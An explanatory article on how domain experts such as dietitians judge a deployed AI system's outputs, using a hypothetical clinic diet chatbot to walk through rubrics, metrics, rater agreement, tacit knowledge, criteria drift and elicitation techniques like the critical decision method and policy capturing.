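# Domain Experts as Evaluators of Deployed AI: Turning Professional Judgement into Metrics

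## What does it mean for domain experts to evaluate a deployed AI system?

In domain expert evaluation, people who know a field professionally judge how well an AI system does its work by examining what it produces. For example, doctors grade medical advice, and teachers grade the hints that a tutoring program gives to pupils. The *domain expert* need not know how the software works. The expert judges a *deployed system*, meaning an AI model together with its instructions, data sources and interface, in use by real users. The organisation that runs the system usually turns the judgements into numbers so that it can compare one month with the next, or the current system with a proposed replacement.

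Suppose a clinic offers its patients with diabetes a chatbot for questions about diet. The chatbot runs on a large language model rented from a technology company, a program that has learned to write text from a large amount of existing text. The clinic has added written instructions, a collection of its own patient leaflets that the software searches before each answer, and a filter that blocks certain topics. The chatbot gives about 10,000 answers a month. Three dietitians supervise it in the time left over from their appointments.

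### Testing a model and evaluating a system

Before releasing a model, a company tests it mostly on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's government AI safety institute (AISI), compares the model to an engine and the system to the whole product around it. A good model doesn't guarantee a good system. A model that tends to invent things may give a false date in a history answer, and in a customer-service chatbot it can state a refund policy that the company never had.

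Part of the difference lies in the software around the model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API, which programmers use to connect directly to a model, and the public website. Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. On one reasoning test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API but fell slightly behind it on the website. Adding publicly circulated copies of the websites' hidden instructions did not close the accuracy gap. The companies do not disclose exactly which version of a model each website runs, so some of the gap may come from different models. Either way, a clinic choosing a product would be relying on a score for something other than what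 its patients will use.

The gap is much larger when people use the models. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Working alone, three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than a control group that used web searches or whatever else they would normally try at home. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the user's first message left out information the model needed. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words and got opposite advice. These models are old by now, and newer ones may well ask better questions. But exam-style benchmarks did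 not predict how poorly people would do with the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the answer right.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, concludes that tests in controlled settings must be combined with repeated measurement after release. It lists six things an operator may want to monitor, including infrastructure, security and legal compliance. Engineers and lawyers can monitor most of these, but the dietitians have to judge whether the answers are good.

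### Why the grader has to know the field

A man who takes insulin tells a diet chatbot that he feels shaky and his meter reads 3.4, and asks whether toast with peanut butter would be a good snack. The chatbot replies that wholegrain toast with peanut butter is an excellent choice because it releases energy slowly and keeps blood sugar steady. But 3.4 millimoles per litre is a low reading, and he needs sugar that acts within minutes, such as fruit juice or glucose tablets. The fat and fibre in the snack slow the absorption of sugar. A friend reading the reply would probably see nothing wrong, because it is reasonable everyday advice for a person with diabetes.

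Real systems make mistakes of this kind. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice*, gave four public chatbots the cases of 36 simulated patients with cirrhosis, a severe scarring of the liver. Twelve of the patients were recovering from hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure. Guidelines advise against routinely restricting protein for such patients because it can cause muscle loss, even though the restriction sounds prudent. Clinicians found a major dietary error in 11 of the 12 answers that one chatbot, Qwen, gave for this group, and most of the errors across the study concerned protein.

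Experts also set different requirements than laypeople and language models do. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher et al., 2024) compared the requirements that dietitians, former clients of dietitians, and language models wrote for the same answers. For advice on breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted products with less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the values for fibre and protein. A former client wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A model wrote a requirement for "a detailed assessment" of the added sugars. Of these, only the dietitian's requirement would reject a detailed, well-written recommendation of a cereal with too much added sugar. With only five dietitians, the study can illustrate the difference but hardly measure it, and none of the five had set requirements for an AI model before.

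*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) adds an institutional argument, which is that a company that grades its own product has a credibility problem, and a regulator that can order an evaluation rarely has the specialist knowledge to design one. The paper comes from people who build expert networks for this purpose and so have a stake in the matter, but their argument seems right.

### Four jobs

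An expert may hold any of four jobs, and they differ a good deal in what they cost and what they can prevent.

Setting criteria means deciding what a good answer must contain or avoid. The dietitians might do this a few times a year, and each decision then applies to every answer the chatbot gives. This is hard because much professional knowledge is tacit, meaning that experts use it in their work but cannot fully state it.

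Grading samples means reading a selection of answers that users have already received and marking each one. At three minutes an answer, 200 answers take ten hours. The grades come too late to help the patients who asked, but the clinic can use them to judge how the chatbot is doing overall.

An expert who approves individual outputs reads each answer before the user does and can change or stop it. This protects the individual patient, but reading all 10,000 answers would take 500 hours a month, roughly three full-time posts, and patients would wait for replies that now take seconds. Rao and colleagues repeat a warning from the research literature that human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. The clinic would more plausibly reserve approval for a narrow class of answers, such as meal plans for pregnant patients.

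Investigating failures means working back from a bad answer to its cause. Singapore AISI recommends reading system logs and conversation transcripts for this, since scores can show where a system is weak without explaining why. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) builds its method around this work. The method assesses whether the running combination of model, prompts, templates, human reviewers and setting can keep finding and repairing its own failures, rather than which model is stronger.

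Employers do not always make clear which job they are offering. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, describes experts whose work grew from advising instructors to shaping an automated grader. They struggled to understand the task, and began to understand the grader's role in it only when they saw sample scores with the grader's explanations. The study recommends that developers tell experts what their role is and train them for it. In the clinic, a dietitian who thinks a requirement is wrong should at least know whether she may change it or has to grade by it.

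### From one answer to a monthly figure

The clinic's software stores the toast answer with its question. At the end of the month, it draws 200 of the 10,000 answers at random, including this one. A dietitian checks it against a list she and her colleagues wrote. One line requires that, when a user reports a low reading, the answer tells them to take fast-acting sugar first. A single requirement like this, which an output meets or fails, or meets to some degree, is a *criterion*. The list and its scoring rules together form a *rubric*. At this clinic, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion that applies to it, so the toast answer fails even if it is friendly and readable.

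Of the 200 answers, 184 pass, so the clinic reports 92% for the month. That figure is a *metric*, a number computed from judgements in a fixed way so that people can compare systems or periods. If the sample is fair, about 800 of the month's answers would have failed. Another random 200 would typically have given a figure within four points of this one, so a move to 90% next month would be little evidence of a real change.

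An average score can also hide problems concentrated in one group of answers. Liu and colleagues had three clinicians mark each answer on a seven-item checklist and separately flag any advice that could plausibly cause harm. Qwen averaged 6.44 out of 7 (92%) across its 36 answers, but clinicians flagged 8 of its 12 answers in the encephalopathy group as potentially harmful.

At the clinic, one of the dietitians and an engineer look into the toast answer. They find in the log that the software searched the leaflets for "snack", found the one on healthy snacking, and missed the one on low blood sugar. The search needs fixing, which no test of the model alone would have revealed.

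The dietitians have read 2% of the month's answers. To cover the rest, the clinic could give the rubric to a *judge model*, an AI model that grades an AI system's outputs. It would first compare the judge's grades with the dietitians' grades on the same answers. Expert grades used as the standard in this way are called *expert labels*. The comparison matters because a judge model may disagree with experts. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) found that dietitians and the judge models of that time picked the same answer out of two in 68% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

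Expert labels are only as consistent as the experts who give them. *Inter-rater reliability* is the degree to which different people give the same output the same grade. In *Digital twin–supported behavioral intention in mothers of young children*, three dietitians each marked the same 30 nutrition answers as appropriate or inappropriate. They marked 19, 17 and 19 of them as appropriate, which the study reports as an average of 60%. Similar totals don't show that the dietitians agreed on individual answers, because two people who each pass 19 of 30 could disagree about as many as 22. The clinic has to compare grades answer by answer to know whether the diet chatbot's 92% depends on who did the grading.

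*Validity* is the degree to which a metric measures what its users take it to measure. The clinic would like 92% to mean that patients get safe and useful advice. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of assumption behind such a reading. Some can be checked from conversations alone, such as whether patients mention their insulin when they ask a question. Others, such as whether patients then follow the advice and whether their blood sugar improves, require data on outcomes and studies of behaviour. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes what can happen when nobody checks. A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's internal validation but then missed 67% of cases.

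### Who counts as a domain expert

The obvious candidate to evaluate the diet chatbot is a registered dietitian who treats people with diabetes. A hospital dietitian who mainly plans tube feeding has the same licence but may have less to offer. Liu and colleagues described their graders in enough detail for readers to judge their expertise. They were a liver surgeon, an internist and a clinical nutritionist, each with more than ten years of practice, and only the nutritionist was a registered dietitian.

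Many papers do not say what makes someone an expert. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 publications that describe building machine-learning systems and refer to experts or non-experts. They found no explicit definition of expertise in 51 of them, and in 29 they could not infer one either. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. When the basis for calling someone an expert was clear, it was most often a profession or qualification, and less often time spent doing the work.

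Credentials are easy to check, but they don't capture all relevant knowledge. Díaz and Smith recount a study in which social work students and members of the local community labelled Twitter posts that might predict violence. The community members recognised details about gangs that the students missed despite their training. Similarly, someone who has managed diabetes through twenty years of night shifts may see that a meal plan is unworkable when a dietitian does not. Such experience is a reason to ask patients too, though it hardly qualifies them to grade insulin advice.

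The review's other main finding is that experts mostly supplied textbook knowledge, meaning separate facts that a person can memorise and repeat, often through annotation, or labelling examples. Experts provided data for training or testing in 37 instances and explained or checked facts in 32. In four they helped to decide what the system should do or how it should work. Díaz and Smith searched only titles, in English, and their papers reach back to the 1990s, so we cannot tell from the counts how clinics or law firms use their experts today. The pattern is still a useful warning for the clinic, because a dietitian who only labelled answers would have marked the toast answer as a fail, moved on, and never heard about the leaflet that the search had missed.

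## Why can experts not simply write down what a good output is?

Asking the clinic's dietitians once for a complete list of requirements, and leaving the grading to someone else, would take the least of their time, but the list would have gaps. They could write part of it in an afternoon, since the rule about fast-acting sugar for a low reading, for example, is standard advice. But they have never put some of what they know into words, and they will think of some requirements only after they have seen what the chatbot writes.

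### Knowing more than one can tell

In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) notes that a cyclist, for example, keeps her balance without being able to say how, and can ride just as well with a mistaken theory of it. He explains that people attend to a whole (focal knowing) by relying on parts to which they are not attending (subsidiary knowing). People recognise a friend's face in this way, though any description they could give of it would fit millions of strangers. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they learn to recognise the disease by practising at the bedside with a teacher.

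Polanyi thought that the parts of a skill could be discovered. Studying a swimmer's movements can identify some of them, and this may help in training, but a learner who has mastered each movement separately still has to learn to coordinate them. Similarly, every line of a rubric may be correct while the list as a whole misses what a dietitian notices. An answer might get the carbohydrates and portion sizes right and still be quite wrong for a patient whose message suggests that she is afraid of eating.

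Polanyi argued that experts can teach a skill without being able to put it into words, because teaching depends on the pupil's own intelligence. The teacher points at examples, and a pupil who sees what they have in common has discovered something the teacher could not say.

### What could be written down with enough effort

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge more mysterious than it needs to be. He classifies it by what keeps it tacit.

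*Relational* tacit knowledge could be put into words, but people may be keeping it secret or may not realise that the listener needs to be told. The dietitians might never mention to the clinic's engineers that a low reading comes before every other concern, because their own colleagues already know it.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge stays tacit because of the limits of the human body. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, the physician Stephen Henry imagines a patient whose rash depends on small changes in skin temperature and antibodies. An instrument could record these changes, but she cannot feel them, so she cannot say exactly when the rash began.

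*Collective* tacit knowledge consists of judgements that people can make because they belong to a society, such as what counts as kindness in a doctor. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the baking, but not the judgement of how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable.

Collins argues that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". He adds that the three usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. A dietitian who struggles to state a requirement therefore cannot easily tell whether she needs more time or is attempting something impossible.

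Henry and his colleagues filmed routine visits to the doctor, then showed the recordings to the doctors and patients and asked about their thoughts and actions. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, things that people had merely failed to notice at the time. This is encouraging for anyone writing a rubric, although the method probably favours that result, since people can comment only on what they can notice on film. However, researchers who study how professionals make decisions often need weeks or months to spell out what those professionals know, according to Commoncog, a blog about expertise.

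Collins wrote before large language models, which have learned much social convention from examples without anyone writing down the rules. His distinction between the explicable and the inexplicable may therefore be a poor guide to what machines can learn, but it is still a useful guide to what the dietitians can put on a list. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, excludes tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, but a clinic can't exclude patients' questions for that reason.

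### When experts give the wrong reasons

Experts who do give reasons may give the wrong ones. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling more than we can know* (1977) argues that people often cannot observe what caused their judgements and offer a plausible theory instead. In one of their studies, people asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Polanyi describes an earlier experiment in which people saw nonsense syllables, some followed by an electric shock. They learned to anticipate the shock, but when asked which syllables had warned them, they named the wrong ones.

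Professionals make similar mistakes about their own work. *Getting under the skin of the primary care consultation* reviews studies in which researchers played doctors recordings of their own appointments. In one study, clinicians listed the information they typically sought before certain decisions, but the recordings showed that they had not sought it. A dietitian's criteria might likewise describe how she believes she judges an answer rather than how she actually does. A grader who followed them faithfully would then give different grades from hers.

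Computer scientists ran into these problems in the 1970s and 1980s when they built expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules supplied by specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, used hundreds of if-then rules to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. Interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules was so slow that Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, called knowledge acquisition its bottleneck. The work often went better when the builders ran the program on a real case and asked a specialist what was wrong with the conclusion. The specialist could then often name a rule that had not come up in the interview.

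The bottleneck should be less severe for a rubric than it was for MYCIN, which could use only what its builders had put into rules. The person or judge model applying a rubric can already roughly interpret a phrase like "suitable for a frightened patient". The dietitians can therefore leave some things vague, though the grades will be less consistent.

### Criteria that appear during grading

The specialists who corrected expert systems were at least partly recalling what they already knew. People who grade AI outputs also seem to decide what counts as good while they are grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people build a set of automatic checks with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and selects the checks that best match the user's grades. The outputs came from a language model that had identified up to three well-known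 entities, such as people or companies, in each of 100 tweets and described each entity in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to mark outputs as good or bad and settle on criteria.

Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they found those criteria only through grading. The researchers named the resulting changes in their criteria *criteria drift*. Two participants chose to grade some outputs before writing any criteria, but they still revised their criteria later. Another wished they had graded first and said that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before writing criteria.

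The drift took two forms. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new type of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, at first failed any output with an extracted entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether the model could list Nike when the tweet said "#Nike", given that hashtags were not supposed to count. This person said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

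A grader who adds a criterion has usually learned something, but a loosened criterion is harder to interpret. The two participants may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. A dietitian who stops insisting on portions in grams after reading fifty answers that say "a small handful" could well be right. But if she relaxed the rule on low readings because the chatbot kept breaking it, patients could come to harm.

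Grades can also go out of date. One participant twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. If the clinic used such grades as expert labels, it would be checking its judge model against a standard the grader had already abandoned.

Shankar and colleagues recruited nine programmers with experience building products on language models. Most worked on a task they had been given that day, and none had a professional standard to apply to it. Dietitians have clinical guidelines and years of experience with patients, so their criteria might drift less.

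### Experts, lay users and models as authors

The breakfast cereal requirements in the previous section come from a study by Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues that examined this question with professionals. They recruited five registered dietitians, with an average of twelve years' experience, five mathematics teachers, with an average of eight, and ten lay users. Five of the lay users had been clients of a dietitian or nutritionist, and the other five had had help from a tutor or teaching assistant. For each of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot, participants first spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers from different models and spent about fifteen minutes revising or adding criteria. Five language models went through the same two stages.

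The experts asked for specific content that was not in the question. For a patient with Crohn's disease, a dietitian gave a formula for daily fluid intake based on body weight, while a lay user wanted a basic explanation of the disease. For a pupil stuck on an equation, a teacher wanted the answer to suggest a different order of operations. Lay users cared more about layout and plain language. The models mostly restated the question as a requirement, for example that the advice should be "clear, actionable" and tailored to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease. The models had deliberately minimal instructions in August 2024, and current models would probably write more specific criteria.

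The table gives the average number of nutrition criteria on five topics that each group wrote before seeing any answers, and the number it added or revised afterwards.

| Topic of the criteria | Dietitians, before / after | Lay users, before / after | Models, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable wording | 0 / 4.2 | 0.6 / 1.8 | 1.2 / 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 / 1.4 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
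| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 / 0.6 | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 / 2.0 | 0 / 0 | 1.2 / 0.2 |
| Managing the diet | 3.4 / 3.6 | 2.2 / 1.4 | 3.6 / 8.2 |

The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether a patient could understand the answers until they had read some. Perhaps they took clarity for granted until they saw answers that lacked it, which would make it relational knowledge in Collins's sense. The teachers wrote very few criteria about understandable wording either before or after reading answers, but they asked for reasons and justifications from the start, as might be expected given that explaining is part of their job.

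The dietitians also kept using their professional knowledge after they had seen the answers. When one answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a criterion to exclude both, but the models did not flag the advice. The models' later criteria tended to describe what the answers already contained, and some contradicted the experts. One model's criterion required an answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. A clinic that asked a model to write its rubric from the chatbot's answers could end up approving whatever the chatbot already does.

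People also based some of their criteria on the answers they saw. After reading an answer that opened by calling the cereal a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to state the verdict right away. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are real criteria drift or resemble overfitting, in which a machine-learning model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Their study can't settle the question, because no group spent the extra fifteen minutes thinking without seeing answers, and nobody tested whether the revised criteria led to better grading. The researchers recommend that experts write their criteria first, from the question alone, and then review outputs if time allows. This seems sensible for the clinic, because the dietitians would have a record of what they wanted before the chatbot could influence them.

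### Do criteria ever settle?

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled their participants' criteria, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a system in use keeps producing new ones. They compare this to courts, where standards are never fully settled because new cases keep arriving. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which introduces a scoring tool called Attune, treats drift as normal and criticises earlier tools for requiring users to state their criteria in advance. But 40-minute sessions cannot show whether criteria would settle after ten hours of grading.

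Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, followed people for longer. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and to give each idea an overall score out of ten. They ran two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and repeated one idea in the second round without telling the participants. The two sets of overall scores for that idea had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their score exactly. One person's score had to move by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded the noise. Yet the weight participants gave to each quality did not change significantly. They seem to have valued the same qualities in both rounds but applied them inconsistently.

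This is some evidence against the view that expert standards constantly change, but it is limited because everyone had to use the same eight qualities. Nobody could add a ninth, and adding criteria was one of the two kinds of drift that Shankar and colleagues saw. The study also found that the weights people said they gave to the qualities, combined with their ratings on each, predicted their overall scores well. This may not answer Nisbett and Wilson, because a person who likes an idea may rate it highly on everything, in which case almost any set of weights would have predicted the overall score.

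Judges decide cases while the law is still developing, and the clinic can similarly use criteria that it may later revise, as long as they stay fixed for a particular use. To choose between two versions of the chatbot, the dietitians have to apply the same list to both, but they can still improve the list next year. They could write a first list without looking at any answers, grade 30 answers, revise the list, regrade those 30 and then grade another batch. Once a new batch leads to no revision that would change a grade, the list is probably good enough for the kinds of question they have sampled. The rule on low readings should hardly change, because it is based on clinical guidelines, while the rules on wording may take several rounds.

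The dietitians would have to check the list again whenever the clinic changed the model or opened the chatbot to a new group, such as pregnant patients. They would also have to keep the chatbot's old answers. If the pass rate rises from 92% in March to 95% in June but the list changed in between, the clinic can't tell whether the chatbot has improved until someone regrades the March answers using the June list.

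## How can tacit judgement be drawn out of an expert?

The dietitians' list grows as they grade, but grading mostly reveals the faults that the chatbot happens to commit. *Elicitation* means drawing knowledge or judgement out of an expert in a structured way. Psychologists and engineers developed most elicitation techniques long before there were chatbots to grade, while training surgeons, building expert systems or studying forecasts. Some techniques help experts put more into words. Others are ways to infer from an expert's choices what must have mattered to her, whether or not she can say it.

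### How much experts leave out

*Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) measured how much experts leave out when they describe their work. The researchers filmed three surgeons as each taught a junior doctor to perform a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The surgeons' department considered all three outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The researchers then interviewed the same surgeons in a structured format to draw up a checklist of 26 essential steps and a list of decisions, such as whether the patient is tolerating the procedure. They compared the films with both lists.

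| Share described while teaching | Surgeon A | Surgeon B | Surgeon C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps mentioned at all | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| Steps with an explanation of how to do them | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| Decisions | 43% | 25% | 38% |

The surgeons supplied the checklist themselves, so between them they knew the missing steps and could state them when asked the right questions. The true gaps may be larger, because nobody could count a step that all three surgeons also left out of the interviews.

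*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar test with a task list that drew on three additional surgeons. The procedure was a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the front of the neck. On average, the three teachers left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In interviews designed to draw out the missing knowledge, they described 44% of the 46 items unprompted and 66% after prompting, which still left out about a third.

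In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt into the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who answered from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. A structured interview produced a description about 70% more complete and accurate, but only one surgeon was interviewed this way, so the difference could partly be due to the surgeon.

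The samples are tiny, but in both teaching studies the surgeons left out decisions more often than actions, and grading an answer about diet consists almost entirely of decisions. The percentages may not carry over to dietitians, because surgeons repeat a procedure until it becomes automatic, whereas dietitians spend much of the day explaining food to people.

### Thinking aloud while grading

In the simplest technique, someone records a dietitian saying whatever passes through her mind as she reads and grades an answer. An analyst transcribes the recording, splits it into statements and sorts them into categories, such as details she noticed, guesses about the patient and rules she applied. A second analyst may sort the same statements independently. Researchers typically look for at least 85% agreement between the two analysts, according to *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman,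 2005), a handbook of elicitation methods. The clinic gets a record of what she attended to and in what order, including passing doubts she would have forgotten by the time she wrote a list.

The colonoscopy teachers left out half or more of the explanations even while thinking aloud, so the technique doesn't capture everything. It is also slow. Hoffman says transcription alone takes seven to ten hours per hour of recording. In two comparisons with other methods, one of them his own, thinking aloud took more effort and yielded less information about the field. Speech recognition has since removed most of the typing, but someone still has to interpret the transcript. Hoffman thinks that reading it for the expert's reasoning, without coding every statement, can still be useful.

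Hard cases tend to reveal more of an expert's judgement than routine ones. Hoffman recorded two experts on aerial photographs as they worked on a radar image that was difficult enough to make them reason slowly and out loud. A dietitian who marks the toast answer as a fail in five seconds will have little to say about it, so the clinic should pick answers that made the dietitians hesitate.

### Reconstructing a difficult case

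*Cognitive task analysis* covers methods that study the thinking behind a skilled task as well as the visible actions. The structured interviews with the surgeons were an example. One widely used version is the critical decision method. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it in 1988 with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco, in a project on fire crew commanders, according to his *Critical Decision Method*. The interviewer asks about a real, unusual event, because that is where expertise made a difference.

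Islam, Weir and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases*, used the method with ten specialists who had an average of 18.5 years' experience. It has four steps:

1. The expert chooses a suitable case, here a recent one that was hard to work out, and tells it from beginning to end.
2. The expert and the interviewer build a timeline and mark the key events and what the expert was trying to achieve at each.
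3. The interviewer goes back over the timeline and asks for detail, for example what information the expert used or what lay behind a gut feeling.
4. The interviewer changes the facts. Islam and colleagues asked what a doctor would have done if the patient had caught a different infection.

Suppose one of the clinic's dietitians recalls a man who asked whether he could skip dinner after a large lunch. She was about to say yes, but checked his medicines first. The interviewer asks why, and she explains that insulin and some diabetes tablets keep lowering blood sugar whether or not the person eats. The interviewer then asks what she would have done if he had taken only metformin, which rarely causes low readings on its own. She says she would have let him skip the meal. The clinic now has a criterion and the conditions under which it applies: when a user plans to miss a meal, the AI must find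 out whether they take insulin or one of those tablets.

The method can also show when experts choose not to act. Islam and colleagues found that the specialists often watched and waited where others might have prescribed an antibiotic. A rubric that lists only what a good answer contains would give no credit for this restraint. Other knowledge is too informal for any official document. Hoffman reports that one weather forecaster predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch.

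Because the method relies on memory, an expert may tidy up the story or supply reasons that occurred to her only later. In *Risk assessment and decision making about in-labour transfer from rural maternity care*, the interviewers tried to limit this by asking 20 midwives and four obstetricians what had influenced their decisions and not asking why. The method also uses unusual cases, so everyday requirements, such as plain wording, may never come up.

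The larger obstacle for a clinic is time. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours analysing one procedure. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* typically calls for more than 15 experts and allows three to six months for the task analysis. Hoffman's handbook includes a shortened version in which the expert walks through her most recent problem, then answers a few set questions about each point on the timeline. The three dietitians could do one case each in an afternoon. The result would be incomplete, but it would probably add several criteria that no one had thought of.

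### Comparing outputs

Many people find it easier to say how two things differ than to say what makes one of them good. The American psychologist George Kelly based the *repertory grid* on this in the 1950s, to find out how his clients saw the people in their lives. For the chatbot, the technique starts with about ten of its answers. The dietitian compares three of them and says how two are alike and the third is different. Her reply gives a dimension with two ends, which Kelly called a construct. She rates all ten answers on it, say from 1 to 5, then does the same with another three, and continues until she starts to repeat herself.

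A dietitian might compare three answers to a patient who is afraid of eating and has been invited to a wedding. Two suggest how to choose from the buffet, and one recommends eating at home first. She says that the first two present the party as something to enjoy and the third presents it as a danger. She might never have listed "treats food as a pleasure" as a criterion, but the lack of it may be close to what troubles her about an answer to such a patient.

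The finished grid has a row for each dimension and a column for each answer. If two rows contain almost the same ratings, the dietitian may have used two names for one quality. The grid doesn't show which end of a dimension is better or how much it matters, so the interviewer has to ask. Some differences will be trivial, such as length. The technique's main weakness is that it only finds dimensions on which the chosen answers differ. If the chatbot never asks about medicines, comparing its answers won't reveal the omission. Adding a few answers written by dietitians would help.

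For a more controlled comparison, an engineer can copy an answer and change one feature, such as replacing "30 grams of nuts" with "a small handful". If the dietitian grades the two versions differently, the feature probably matters to her, even if she has never mentioned it. A series of versions can also locate a threshold. In an answer to someone with a low blood sugar reading, the advice to take sugar might come in the first sentence, after one paragraph of explanation, or at the end. The dietitian's grades show how late the advice can come before the answer fails, which is more useful than a criterion such as "give the advice promptly".

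Each pair tests one change in one answer, though, and the same change might not matter in another. Eight features, each present or absent, give 256 combinations, so the clinic has to choose which to test. A dietitian who sees the two copies side by side will guess what the test is about and may give the feature more weight than she normally would. Putting the copies in different batches makes this less likely.

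### Recovering an expert's weights

None of these techniques says what the dietitian does when an answer is strong on one quality and weak on another. *Policy capturing* estimates this from her grades. An analyst describes each case by the same set of features, the expert gives each case an overall rating, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce her ratings:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

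Each x is a feature of the case and each b is its weight. The analyst can then compare the weights with those the expert says she uses. Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, suggested using such models as early as 1923 to find out "what is on the corn judge's mind" (Dawes, 1979, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*).

For example, the engineer prepares eight safe answers to questions about evening meals, so that every combination of three features occurs once. A dietitian at the clinic then rates each answer from 0 to 10.

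| Gives amounts in grams | Uses foods the patient already eats | Explains the reasons | Rating | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 3 | 3.0 |
| yes | no | no | 4 | 4.0 |
| no | yes | no | 7 | 6.5 |
| yes | yes | no | 7 | 7.5 |
| no | no | yes | 4 | 4.0 |
| yes | no | yes | 5 | 5.0 |
| no | yes | yes | 7 | 7.5 |
| yes | yes | yes | 9 | 8.5 |

Because the design is balanced, each weight is the difference between two averages. The four answers with familiar foods average 7.5 and the four without average 4.0, so the weight for familiar foods is 3.5. The same calculation gives 1.0 each for amounts and reasons, and the starting value b₀ is 3.0. Familiar foods make up 64% of the total weight, and amounts and reasons make up 18% each.

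Before rating, the dietitian divided 100 points among the three features by importance, giving 50 to amounts, 30 to reasons and only 20 to familiar foods. The regression doesn't show whether its weights or hers are better. Perhaps her training stressed exact amounts, and years of practice have taught her that patients only follow a plan built on food they like. Or perhaps familiar foods simply make an answer pleasant to read. The exercise is useful mainly because seeing the two sets of weights gives her something specific to explain.

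Eight answers are far too few for real use. Dawes advises 15 to 20 cases per feature before expecting fitted weights to predict new cases better than equal weights, which means 45 to 60 answers here. In real answers, features also tend to occur together. If long answers usually give both amounts and reasons, regression can't reliably separate the effects of the two. The analyst also chooses the features, so a quality nobody thought to code gets no weight.

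The formula also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Under these weights, an answer about a low reading could fail to mention sugar and still make up for it with familiar foods and clear reasons, though no dietitian would accept that answer. The clinic should keep such requirements as conditions that every answer has to meet, and use the regression only for answers that meet them.

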